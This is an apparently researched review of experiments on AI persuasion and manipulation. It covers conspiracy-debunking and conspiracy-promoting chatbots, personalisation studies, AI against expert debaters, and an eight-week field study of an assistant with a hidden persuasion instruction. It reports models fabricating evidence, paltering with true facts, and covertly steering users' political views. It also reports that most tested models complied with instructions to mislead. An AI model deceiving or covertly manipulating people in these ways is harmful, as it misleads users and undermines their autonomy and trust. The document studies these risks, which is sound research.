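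This is encouraging for researchers who need to deceive people and then undo the deception. It is weaker evidence that corrections would work outside research, where someone spreading falsehoods won't give the transcript to a corrector. Participants also gave their final ratings immediately after the correction, so it isn't known whether the effect lasts. The correction may not have fully undone the first conversation, either. Belief fell by 12.1 points among people who heard only the case against their theory, about twice as much as among those who heard the case for it and then the correction. The two conversations had different instructions, so this comparison is rough.

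#### Telling the model to be truthful

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The rise in belief shrank by roughly two thirds, while the model remained about as good at lowering belief. The rise shrank partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts.

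When it did cooperate, it still had 64% of the effect of the standard version. Even the most accurate quarter of truth-constrained conversations raised belief by about 5 points. The model had switched to what the researchers call paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. It could pick out suggestive facts and omit the context that made them innocent, so a fact-checker might find nothing to correct.

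Of the four newer models in the last experiment, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved as if it were already under a truthfulness rule. When asked to promote conspiracies, it usually argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

### Which of these chatbots manipulated anyone

The experiments include three chatbots. A debunker argues against a conspiracy theory with evidence. A fabricating promoter argues for one and invents evidence when needed. A truthful promoter argues for one using only accurate claims. Most people would say that the fabricating promoter manipulates and the debunker does not. A good account of manipulation should explain why, and it should also cover the truthful promoter.

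#### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Their main concern is the damage to the person's autonomy, beyond any financial loss. The cases in their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), include advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers and profiling for election campaigns.

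On this account, the debunker doesn't manipulate people. Participants knew it was a machine and could read its arguments. The standard design apparently didn't tell them that it was trying to change their minds, but the AI's first reply made that fairly plain, and *Just the facts* showed that announcing the aim didn't make the AI less persuasive. Passing the same debunker off as a trainee social worker does count as manipulation, because some of its influence then depends on the listener's mistake about who is speaking. Both promoters exploit the listener's inability to check by hiding something important. The fabricating one hides that its evidence is invented, and the truthful one hides what it left out.

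But people can also manipulate each other openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation, and several of them, such as nagging and emotional blackmail, are done openly. In emotional blackmail, someone makes it clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship unless he gets his way, which works only if the target notices. A companion chatbot that said it would be hurt if its user logged off would be doing something similar.

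#### Bypassing reason

A second idea is that manipulation works without engaging the target's capacity to reason. By this test, the debunker is again not manipulative, since removing its counterevidence removed its effect. But the fabricating promoter also seems to pass. Its listeners heard a dozen or so specific claims bearing on the question and adjusted their beliefs to match, as reasonable people do with evidence. Their reasoning worked even though the claims were false.

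A counterexample from philosophers has the same structure. A candidate who is privately indifferent to religion scatters biblical phrases through his speeches so that devout voters will think he is like them. They infer that he shares their values and vote for him. He needs them to reason, because the trick depends on that inference. The account can be repaired by counting the exploitation of someone's reasoning as manipulation, along with its avoidance, as El-Sayed and colleagues do when they include misrepresenting information. But the repaired account then relies mostly on exploitation to explain what makes influence manipulative.

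#### Trying to induce a faulty mental state

The philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the broad idea that manipulation gets people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. That would also cover honest persuasion, and his account of trickery separates the two. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls this the most influential account and summarises it as the view that manipulation is an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. For example, a manipulator might try to make someone believe what the evidence doesn't support, or fear something harmless.

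On this account, both promoters clearly count as manipulative. The researchers thought the theories were implausible and instructed the model to make people believe them anyway, so they were trying to produce beliefs they themselves considered faulty. Participants consented and the researchers corrected the beliefs afterwards, which bears on whether this was wrong but not on whether it was manipulation. The truthful promoter counts even though its sentences were accurate, because the aim was still to get people to draw a conclusion the evidence didn't support.

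Whether the debunking chatbot manipulates people depends on how it argues. In the first experiment that had GPT-4o argue both for and against conspiracy theories, 11.8% of its claims against them were false, and the prompt had allowed it to make claims up. Someone who gives up a false belief because of fabricated evidence has reached the right conclusion for a bad reason. If the operator intended that, the operator tricked them, though for a good cause.

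Noggle's account has trouble with persuaders who have no view about what their targets ought to believe. A marketing firm's software, for example, might write a thousand versions of a message and keep the ones that bring in the most sales. Some of those give good reasons to buy, and others play on loneliness. Nobody at the firm has read them or is trying to make anyone err, so on Noggle's account nobody is being tricked. Yet customers who received the messages that play on loneliness would have a fair complaint.

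#### Not caring whether there are good reasons

That firm is plainly manipulative by Klenk's own account. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation is "sometimes hidden, always careless". A manipulator wants a certain effect and does not care whether the method shows the target any reasons for it. This account covers emotional blackmail, the religious speeches and the untested messages, whether or not anyone hides anything.

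The fabricating promoter was careless in this sense by design, because it was prompted to make the most compelling case with any evidence that would help. The truthful promoter's claims each had to be accurate, but they didn't have to add up to a reason for believing the theory. Whether the debunker was careless depends on its operator's aim. Costello, Pennycook and Rand wanted to learn whether good evidence changes minds, so they cared about the reasons. A company that gave its chatbot the same prompt, but would have been just as happy if flattery had worked, would be manipulating people with true statements. This is awkward for the person being persuaded, because the transcripts from the two chatbots could be identical.

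Klenk's account also seems too broad. People wear good suits to job interviews because suits make a favourable impression, without considering whether the suit reveals a reason to hire them. Few people would call that manipulation. The account needs some limit based on how much the influence matters or what the target is entitled to expect.

#### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues found that notions of manipulation draw on four factors: whether the system has an incentive to change someone, whether it does so intentionally, whether it does so covertly, and whether the person is harmed. Their proposed definition uses the first three, calling a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human intentionally and covertly.

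The debunker has the first two marks, since it is plainly trying to change beliefs, but it lacks the third, covertness, as long as its identity and aim are disclosed. Both promoters have all three. They also support leaving harm out of the definition. The fabricating promoter lied to participants for several minutes to change their minds, but they ended the study more sceptical than they began it, so any lasting harm was probably small.

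Because the definition requires covertness, it excludes emotional blackmail, as Susser and colleagues' definition does. It may also count harmless cases as manipulation. For example, a tutoring program that gives a discouraged child a few easy sums to restore her confidence has an incentive to change her, and does so on purpose and without telling her. Anyone reluctant to call that manipulation will want to restore harm as a requirement.

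Noggle's and Klenk's accounts handle these experiments best, because only they explain what is wrong with the truthful promoter without treating every omission as a secret. Applying Noggle's account requires evidence of what the operator believed, while applying Klenk's requires evidence of what the operator checked for, which is usually recorded in prompts, test results and selection rules.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

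Noggle's account of manipulation requires an attempt and Klenk's requires an aim, but philosophers disagree about whether a language model can attempt or aim at anything. One of the opening questions in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, an essay collection, is whether manipulation by algorithmic systems differs notably from manipulation by humans.

The question is easy to answer for the promoters, because people wrote the aim into the system prompt in plain English. If a propagandist used the same prompt, the propagandist would be the manipulator and the model would be the instrument. The model would not need intentions of its own, just as a forged letter can deceive its reader without having any.

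Cases in which no human has the relevant intention are harder. Suppose a man sincerely believes that aircraft are spraying chemicals, and asks a model for an accurate and persuasive case. The model uses true statements to give a false impression, and his neighbours are misled, though he wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Or suppose a company trains a chatbot on whatever keeps people talking, and the chatbot learns to alarm them. If manipulation requires a human intention, nobody was manipulated in either case, however closely the conversation resembles one in which somebody was.

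Carroll and colleagues include "as if" in their definition to address this problem. Like El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 definition, theirs leaves open what, if anything, is going on inside the system. It depends only on whether the system behaves as one would expect of something pursuing the aim. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues do something comparable when they measure whether a model "attempted" to persuade. They use an automated judge to determine whether the model's first substantive reply argues for the assigned side, and the judge agrees with human coders about as well as the coders agree with one another.

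A behavioural test can show that a message was manipulative, but not who was at fault. If only humans can be responsible, as Coeckelbergh assumes, the blame must fall on someone who made a choice. An operator who tells a model to invent evidence is clearly at fault. An operator who rewards a system for its effect and never checks how it achieves that effect has also made a choice, and is careless, whereas the man who sincerely believes the chemtrails theory is at most credulous.

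Developers have choices too. Given the same instructions to mislead, GPT-5.2 complied in 21% of conversations, while the other three newer models complied in 88% to 97%. The companies behind those three could presumably have trained their models to refuse more often. What an operator does with the models is still the operator's act, but the companies share the forward-looking responsibility, since one instruction about truthfulness removed most of GPT-4o's power to promote falsehoods.

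### Who chooses which beliefs to correct

Even a chatbot that never manipulates can be objectionable if it exists to improve other people's beliefs. Somebody has to decide which beliefs are mistaken, and the people who hold them may not have asked for help. In the 2024 experiments, participants named the theory themselves, but the researchers used a model to classify it as a conspiracy theory or not, and had chosen the chatbot's side before the conversations began. Boissin and colleagues also targeted non-conspiracy beliefs, using one copy of GPT-4o to judge whether each belief conflicted with expert consensus and another to argue against those that did.

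Official opinion is sometimes wrong, and people do sometimes conspire. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues fact-checked their participants' theories and rated 91% false, 2% true and the rest in between. One recurring topic was the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which serious people still debate. A system that lowers belief in everything it classes as a conspiracy theory will be right most of the time, but it will make the same mistakes with every user.

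The objection is strongest in the Trump experiment. Between three and eleven days after the shooting, when the gunman's motives were unknown, the researchers had the model reduce people's belief in a conspiracy. It often gave them the good advice to be patient and not to treat missing information as proof of a plot, but the same advice applied to ruling a plot out. The evidence supported uncertainty, while the model was instructed only to lower belief. Participants seem to have noticed that something was missing. Their belief in a conspiracy fell, but their trust in the official explanation didn't significantly rise, perhaps, as the researchers say, because there was no clear official explanation to trust.

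Defenders of these chatbots can reply that arguing with people is the opposite of paternalism. A paternalist overrides your judgement for your own good, while someone who gives you reasons leaves the decision with you. You can answer back, walk away or keep your belief, as most of the 2024 participants did. It is also somewhat condescending to assume that believers are driven by psychological needs and that evidence would be wasted on them. The experiments suggest that many such people were willing to reconsider, and that previous corrections had not addressed what they actually thought.

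This seems right about an open, truthful debunker talking to people who have agreed to take part. But it relies on listeners being able to assess the reasons they are given, and in practice that ability is limited. In a typical conversation, the newer models wrote about 2,580 words and participants wrote about 120. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues conclude that invented facts persuaded people as well as real ones because people cannot check the accuracy of claims in mid-conversation. They also found that people who trusted AI more were more persuaded, whichever direction the model argued. So participants who felt convinced by the evidence were, to some extent, relying on their trust in the AI. An operator that wants to respect its listeners would have to do more than tell the truth. It could link to sources, admit which points are uncertain, and publish its system prompt.

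The choice of which beliefs to correct also matters for a practical reason. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people primed most heavily to see a chatbot as biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A chatbot that seems to correct beliefs from only one side of politics will lose the people it is most meant to reach. Paternalism is least worrying when someone asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true, because that person has chosen both the belief to examine and when to examine it. A platform that searched its users' posts for suspect opinions and started conversations about them would make both choices for its users, even if its arguments were perfectly accurate.

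## How much personal information adds to persuasion

The debunking chatbot changed many people's minds without having profiles of them. Neither the Zurich experiment nor Cima and colleagues' ratings established that a profile makes a reply more persuasive. Other researchers have tested this directly by giving personal information to some persuaders but not others. The results of the two best-known experiments seem to conflict.

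### Six facts about an opponent

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people each debate either another participant or GPT-4 by text for ten minutes. Each person argued a randomly assigned side of a randomly assigned proposition, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

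GPT-4 with personal data was the most persuasive opponent. Compared with a human who had no data, it raised the odds that a participant would end at a higher level of agreement with the other side by 81.2%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a human would have achieved this with 30% of participants, GPT-4 with data would have achieved it with about 44%, not the 54% that an 81.2% rise in probability would give. Giving human debaters the same six facts had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness.

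The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to people without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the difference between GPT-4 and people. GPT-4 without data also had 21.9% higher odds than people without it, though that lead could easily be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so personal data raised GPT-4's own odds by about 49%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this gain as statistically significant, but corrected a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (2026). The p-value is 0.07, not 0.04, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% fall in the odds to a 127.6% rise. The researchers now advise caution about crediting GPT-4's advantage to personalisation.

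*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, still cites the larger figure, 81.2%, as the gain over a persuader without personal data and omits that this persuader was human. The researchers assumed that personalisation makes messages more persuasive and personalised the messages from every model they tested, so their experiment doesn't test that assumption.

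GPT-4 chose different arguments when it had participants' personal information, but its style stayed the same, Salvi said in PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*. In debates about universal basic income, for example, it framed the policy according to the participant's party.

### The same model with and without a profile

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 91,000 conversations between AI models and 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to move them towards it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

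The researchers tested three ways of using personal information. The simplest was to put the participant's starting score and their explanation of it into the prompt. The second was to train models on past conversations accompanied by this information and nine demographic and political facts. The third was to train a separate model on the same information to choose, at each turn, the draft most likely to persuade that participant. Compared with the same kind of conversation without personal information, personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

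With this many conversations, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, more than twenty times as much. If a group's average agreement started at 50, an ordinary conversation would raise it to 59.4, and one in which the model had a profile would raise it to a little over 59.8.

Neither number shows how many people changed sides. An extra 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved by that much, or that one person in a hundred moved by 43 points and nobody else moved. Someone who goes from 20 to 35 still disagrees, while someone who goes from 48 to 52 has changed sides with a much smaller shift.

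Other changes had much larger effects than adding personal information. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial phase were 3.50 points apart in persuasiveness.

### Why the two results can differ

| | Salvi and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
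|---|---|---|
| Format | Timed debate, with an assigned side | Open conversation, seven turns on average |
| Personal data | Six demographic facts | Starting opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine further facts |
| Headline comparison | GPT-4 with data against a human without | AI with data against AI without |
| Outcome | Odds of higher agreement on a 5-point scale | Average shift on a 0–100 scale |
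| Headline result | +81.2% | +0.43 points |

The corrected debate result is consistent with the larger experiment. Salvi and colleagues held only 150 debates in each of their four main conditions, and their confidence interval for the effect of personal data is wide enough to include a very small gain. Their headline figure is also less striking when converted to a share of the scale. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data beat human opponents by 0.36 on a scale that spans four points, or about 9% of its length. That is close to the result of a later experiment, in which AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points on a 0–100 scale. The debates are therefore fairly good evidence that a model can out-argue a layperson, but weak evidence about how much the personal data helped.

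The format may also have made personal data more useful. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so it had room for few arguments, and knowing someone's party could help it choose them. A model in an open conversation can offer a dozen arguments and see which ones the person responds to. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for a larger benefit in short exchanges.

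Experiments with single messages give only limited support to the idea that personal information makes them more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 try to change the opinions of 3,681 Americans on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. Some people read a generic message, some read one tailored to their survey answers, and others had one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. Each approach shifted opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, so they would probably have missed a difference of 0.43 points.

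Hackenburg and Margetts, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, likewise found that GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its untailored ones. They had instructed the model to hide the targeting, since voters tend to disapprove of it. The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against treating this result as proof that personalisation cannot work. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), and said that a better model or another method might have a larger effect.

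Some psychologists have found that personalization makes political messages more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that people rated political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and said they would donate more to the politicians who used them. Intended donations differed by about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation in how liberal the participant was. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reported that political advertisements matched to a person's personality worked better than others. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in three later studies that warning people about the targeting did not remove this advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

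The disagreement probably comes partly from what researchers measured. Some studies asked people how persuasive a message seemed or how much they would give, which doesn't show whether their opinions changed. Studies also tailored messages to different traits. Teeny and Matz argue that a person's demographics may mean little to them, and that personality or moral values are a better basis for tailoring. The experiment with 76,977 people did not test personality profiles, so it cannot settle that question.

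A missing comparison group can also make personalisation look more effective than it is. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) describe research by Lin and colleagues on political chatbots, in which personalisation appeared to be the best strategy across three experiments. When a fourth experiment included people who received no personalised answers, there was no significant difference. Yazan and colleagues make the same criticism of the 2024 conspiracy experiments, because the AI answered the participant's own reasons in every conversation about a conspiracy theory.

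### When tailoring misses or backfires

An operator who guesses at people's traits will sometimes guess wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested how such mistakes affect persuasion, in two experiments with a total of 1,300 Americans. Each participant read a short social media post for each of six cancer charities, then could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person with the opposite traits. For example, a religious, right-leaning older man might see an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

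In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, but more than posts tailored to the wrong person. In the second, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus each, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. Tailored posts therefore raised a quarter of a cent more per post than generic ones.

The ratings are less favourable to tailoring. In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's generic and correctly tailored posts almost identically for persuasiveness, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7, but rated the wrongly tailored ones about 0.4 lower, at 4.55. Human-written posts showed no such drop. The test was extreme, since a real profile is rarely wrong in every respect, but partial errors must be common. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o did only moderately better than chance when it guessed people's politics from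 their comments in a single non-political subreddit.

Correct personal information can backfire too. Yazan and colleagues gave 407 British participants a fictional case in which experts recommended setting aside money for the risks of a city's new flood barrier. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It used the same counterarguments with everyone, but for some participants it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. The researchers call this contextualisation, although it tailors the message to the person rather than the conversation. They also varied the assistant's warmth, which meant using emojis and praising the question.

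The plain, neutral assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. References to the person's background and warmth each reduced this effect by about 7 points, but an assistant with both features lowered confidence about as much as the plain one. The references added around 21 words that had no bearing on the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. They may also have made the attempt to persuade more obvious. The researchers did not test either explanation.

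None of this changed what people decided. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, whichever assistant they had talked to, including the one with no personal touches. The fictional setting may have made it unusually easy to switch, since nobody had an opinion to defend or anything to lose.

### Why AI beat debaters and canvassers

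Earlier comparisons of models with human persuaders varied in their results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. The most demanding comparison so far is Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the latest version of the study mentioned earlier in connection with Zurich. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who had agreed to take part but did not know whether they were talking to a human. The models were instructed to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025.

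| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters had considerable help. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. During coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw what it would have written in their place. They could also win up to £1,000.

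In this study, 48% of people who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. The difference was then 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. Without these limits, the AI answered in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With them, its average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. People rated the limited AI as more human but its arguments as weaker, and felt they had learned less from it.

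Across the groups of people and versions of AI, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation, and the researchers offer several possible reasons for it. Each claim may add a little, a long list may make a case look strong, or more claims may improve the odds that a person meets the one argument that matters to them. If the last reason is right, it helps explain why profiles add so little, because when a model can make 37 claims, there is no need to predict which one will work.

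In a separate experiment, AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than a conversation on an unrelated subject did, and Claude raised 21.3 pence more.

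### Claims that nobody checks

A model that persuades by supplying information may leave people better informed, but only if the information is true. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The methods that increased persuasion tended to lower accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

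The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy apparently fell as a side effect of producing more claims.

In the 2026 study, listeners were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when more of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

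As in the conspiracy experiments, people were weighing evidence but couldn't tell which parts to trust. An operator who selects for persuasiveness and never checks accuracy is careless in Klenk's sense, even if they use no personal data.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

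In an earlier, shorter follow-up, the effect decayed more slowly. One month after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift. By contrast, conspiracy beliefs stayed lower for two months, with no significant rebound. Perhaps news and conversation gradually restore people's earlier policy opinions, while there is less to revive a factual belief once it has lost its support.

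A lasting shift of 1.9 points from one conversation of about 14 minutes is still notable, and it is some evidence that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers. But if the 0.43 points from personalisation faded at the same rate, less than a tenth of a point would remain. Paid participants also give a chatbot more attention than most people would. Kalla and colleagues tested covert persuasion in ordinary use over eight weeks and found that it had little effect.

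### Whether a chatbot that knows people gains their trust

Personal information could also work slowly, by making people trust the source. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites research in which personalised health advice from AI raised people's trust, which made them more willing to adopt it. An experiment that measures opinions straight after one conversation would largely miss such an effect.

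In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested whether personal information made a chatbot more persuasive. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot kept no information between sessions, another received summaries of previous conversations, and a third received a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire.

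Most of the changes came from repeated use. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent and useful, and personalisation made no significant difference to any of this. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's suggestions than the group without personalisation, perhaps because the personalisation seemed presumptuous, but the gap narrowed over the week. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the early difference.

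Participants in every group disclosed more about themselves each day, but the number of disclosures grew faster with the chatbot that had a memory. Those participants did not report feeling any more open. The result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. If it holds up, a chatbot with a memory could build a richer profile of people without their deciding to share more. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a longer trial by Kirk and others, in which personalisation made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool, though it didn't make the AI more likeable.

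Seeing a chatbot as a friend might make someone easier to persuade, but there is little evidence that it does. In the flood-barrier experiment, neither background references nor warmth significantly changed trust, and trust did not explain their effect on persuasion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews charity experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language or personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much they gave. None of these experiments followed people who had relied on the same assistant for months before it tried to change their minds.

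### Whether worries about tailoring are misplaced

Because tailoring adds so little, people can worry less about one popular fear, though not necessarily about tailoring in general. There is little evidence that a model can use someone's age, gender and politics to find arguments they cannot resist, and a campaign would gain more by telling its model to use facts than by buying a database of personal information.

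But a small benefit makes profiling harder to defend, because an extra half a point of persuasion is a poor justification for the intrusion of reading years of someone's posts. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were also uncomfortable with advertisers using inferences about them, whether or not the advertisements would have worked.

The 0.43 points also measure less than "tailoring" suggests. People in the comparison group wrote back to the model, which could answer their objections and return to whatever interested them. The experiment therefore shows only what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person, and not how much the adapting itself contributes. In the same experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that gain presumably came from responding to the individual, but conversations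 also leave room for more claims, and the experiments did not separate the two effects. A rule that banned stored profiles would still allow a model to adapt to a person during a conversation.

Profiles can also help an operator choose whom to approach. These experiments could not measure that use, because the researchers assigned people to conversations at random. In 2025, the average conversation moved people who initially disagreed by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for participants as a whole. Part of that 5.8-point difference arises because people who disagreed had further to move, and they may also be less willing to start a conversation. Even so, the difference is more than ten times the gain from giving the model personal information. An operator could search people's posts for those who disagree, then make the same case to each of them.

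## A chatbot that argued covertly with its users for eight weeks

Most of the experiments that found large effects paid people to discuss a set subject with a model instructed to persuade them, so they measure what happens once such a conversation has started. Kalla, Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski wanted to know what a persuasive chatbot could do when its users chose what to talk about. It might rarely get a chance to argue its case. But people might trust a familiar assistant more than an unfamiliar one in a survey, and the familiar assistant would have weeks to repeat its arguments.

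### An ordinary assistant with a hidden instruction

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Those who already used another chatbot could bring over a document describing their preferences. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to try the assistant on tasks such as planning trips, and average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

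In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. The covert group of 1,422 people used an assistant with an extra instruction in its system prompt. A control group of 1,106 used the same assistant without that instruction. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Participants earned $4 for each of the next eight weeks in which they held at least ten conversations.

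The researchers chose universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone, because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. The assistant argued against each user's initial view of the policy. It was told to wait for a suitable moment, then add one or two sentences as "a natural continuation, not a lecture", at most once per conversation. If no opening came, it was to leave the subject alone. A second model checked these remarks, and the system cut closing paragraphs that looked forced.

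### How seldom the subject came up

Kalla and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see the assistant mention basic income at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economic news story to users' daily digests and suggested economic and financial topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

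Even these figures overstate how much persuasion took place. The assistant mentioned the policy in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and did not always argue a side when it did. By the time the final survey opened, it had clearly argued its assigned side to only 44% of the group. Arguments against the policy were harder to work into a conversation and often began by granting the policy's benefits.

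### Eight weeks compared with one conversation

The main outcome combined answers to three questions about basic income. The researchers report how much it changed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. They also counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote for the policy, and any other answer as a vote against it.

| | Eight weeks of covert remarks | One open conversation |
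|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in hypothetical votes, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median length of the passages naming the policy, per conversation that raised it | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect is barely statistically significant. The researchers had registered a one-sided test in advance, which gave a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, and the lower end of the confidence interval is almost exactly zero. The seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign of one building up. The one-point shift in votes could easily be due to chance. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that any covert effect was small than that it existed.

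Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy. They divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and participants in survey experiments always receive the message. Low exposure explains only part of the small effect here, since adjusting for the people who never heard the assigned argument raises the estimate only to 0.068. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Passing remarks seem to persuade only weakly, which fits the earlier finding that models persuade mainly by supplying many claims.

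Timing accounts for some of the tenfold gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas someone in the covert group might last have heard about basic income weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099. That comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers chose it afterwards and people's own behaviour determined who was in it. The effect of open conversations also fades. If it faded at the rate found in the 2025 experiments on British adults, roughly 0.14 would remain after a month. A second survey four weeks later would have shown how much remained, but the researchers cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

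### Covert persuasion when people raise the subject

A pilot on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. During the four-week introduction, the researchers randomly gave some participants an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health. They gave the others one instructed to present a balanced account, and paid everyone to discuss social media with their assistant. Attitudes in the first group were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable, about five times the effect on attitudes to basic income. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and a non-significant 0.03 about nine weeks after the instructions ended.

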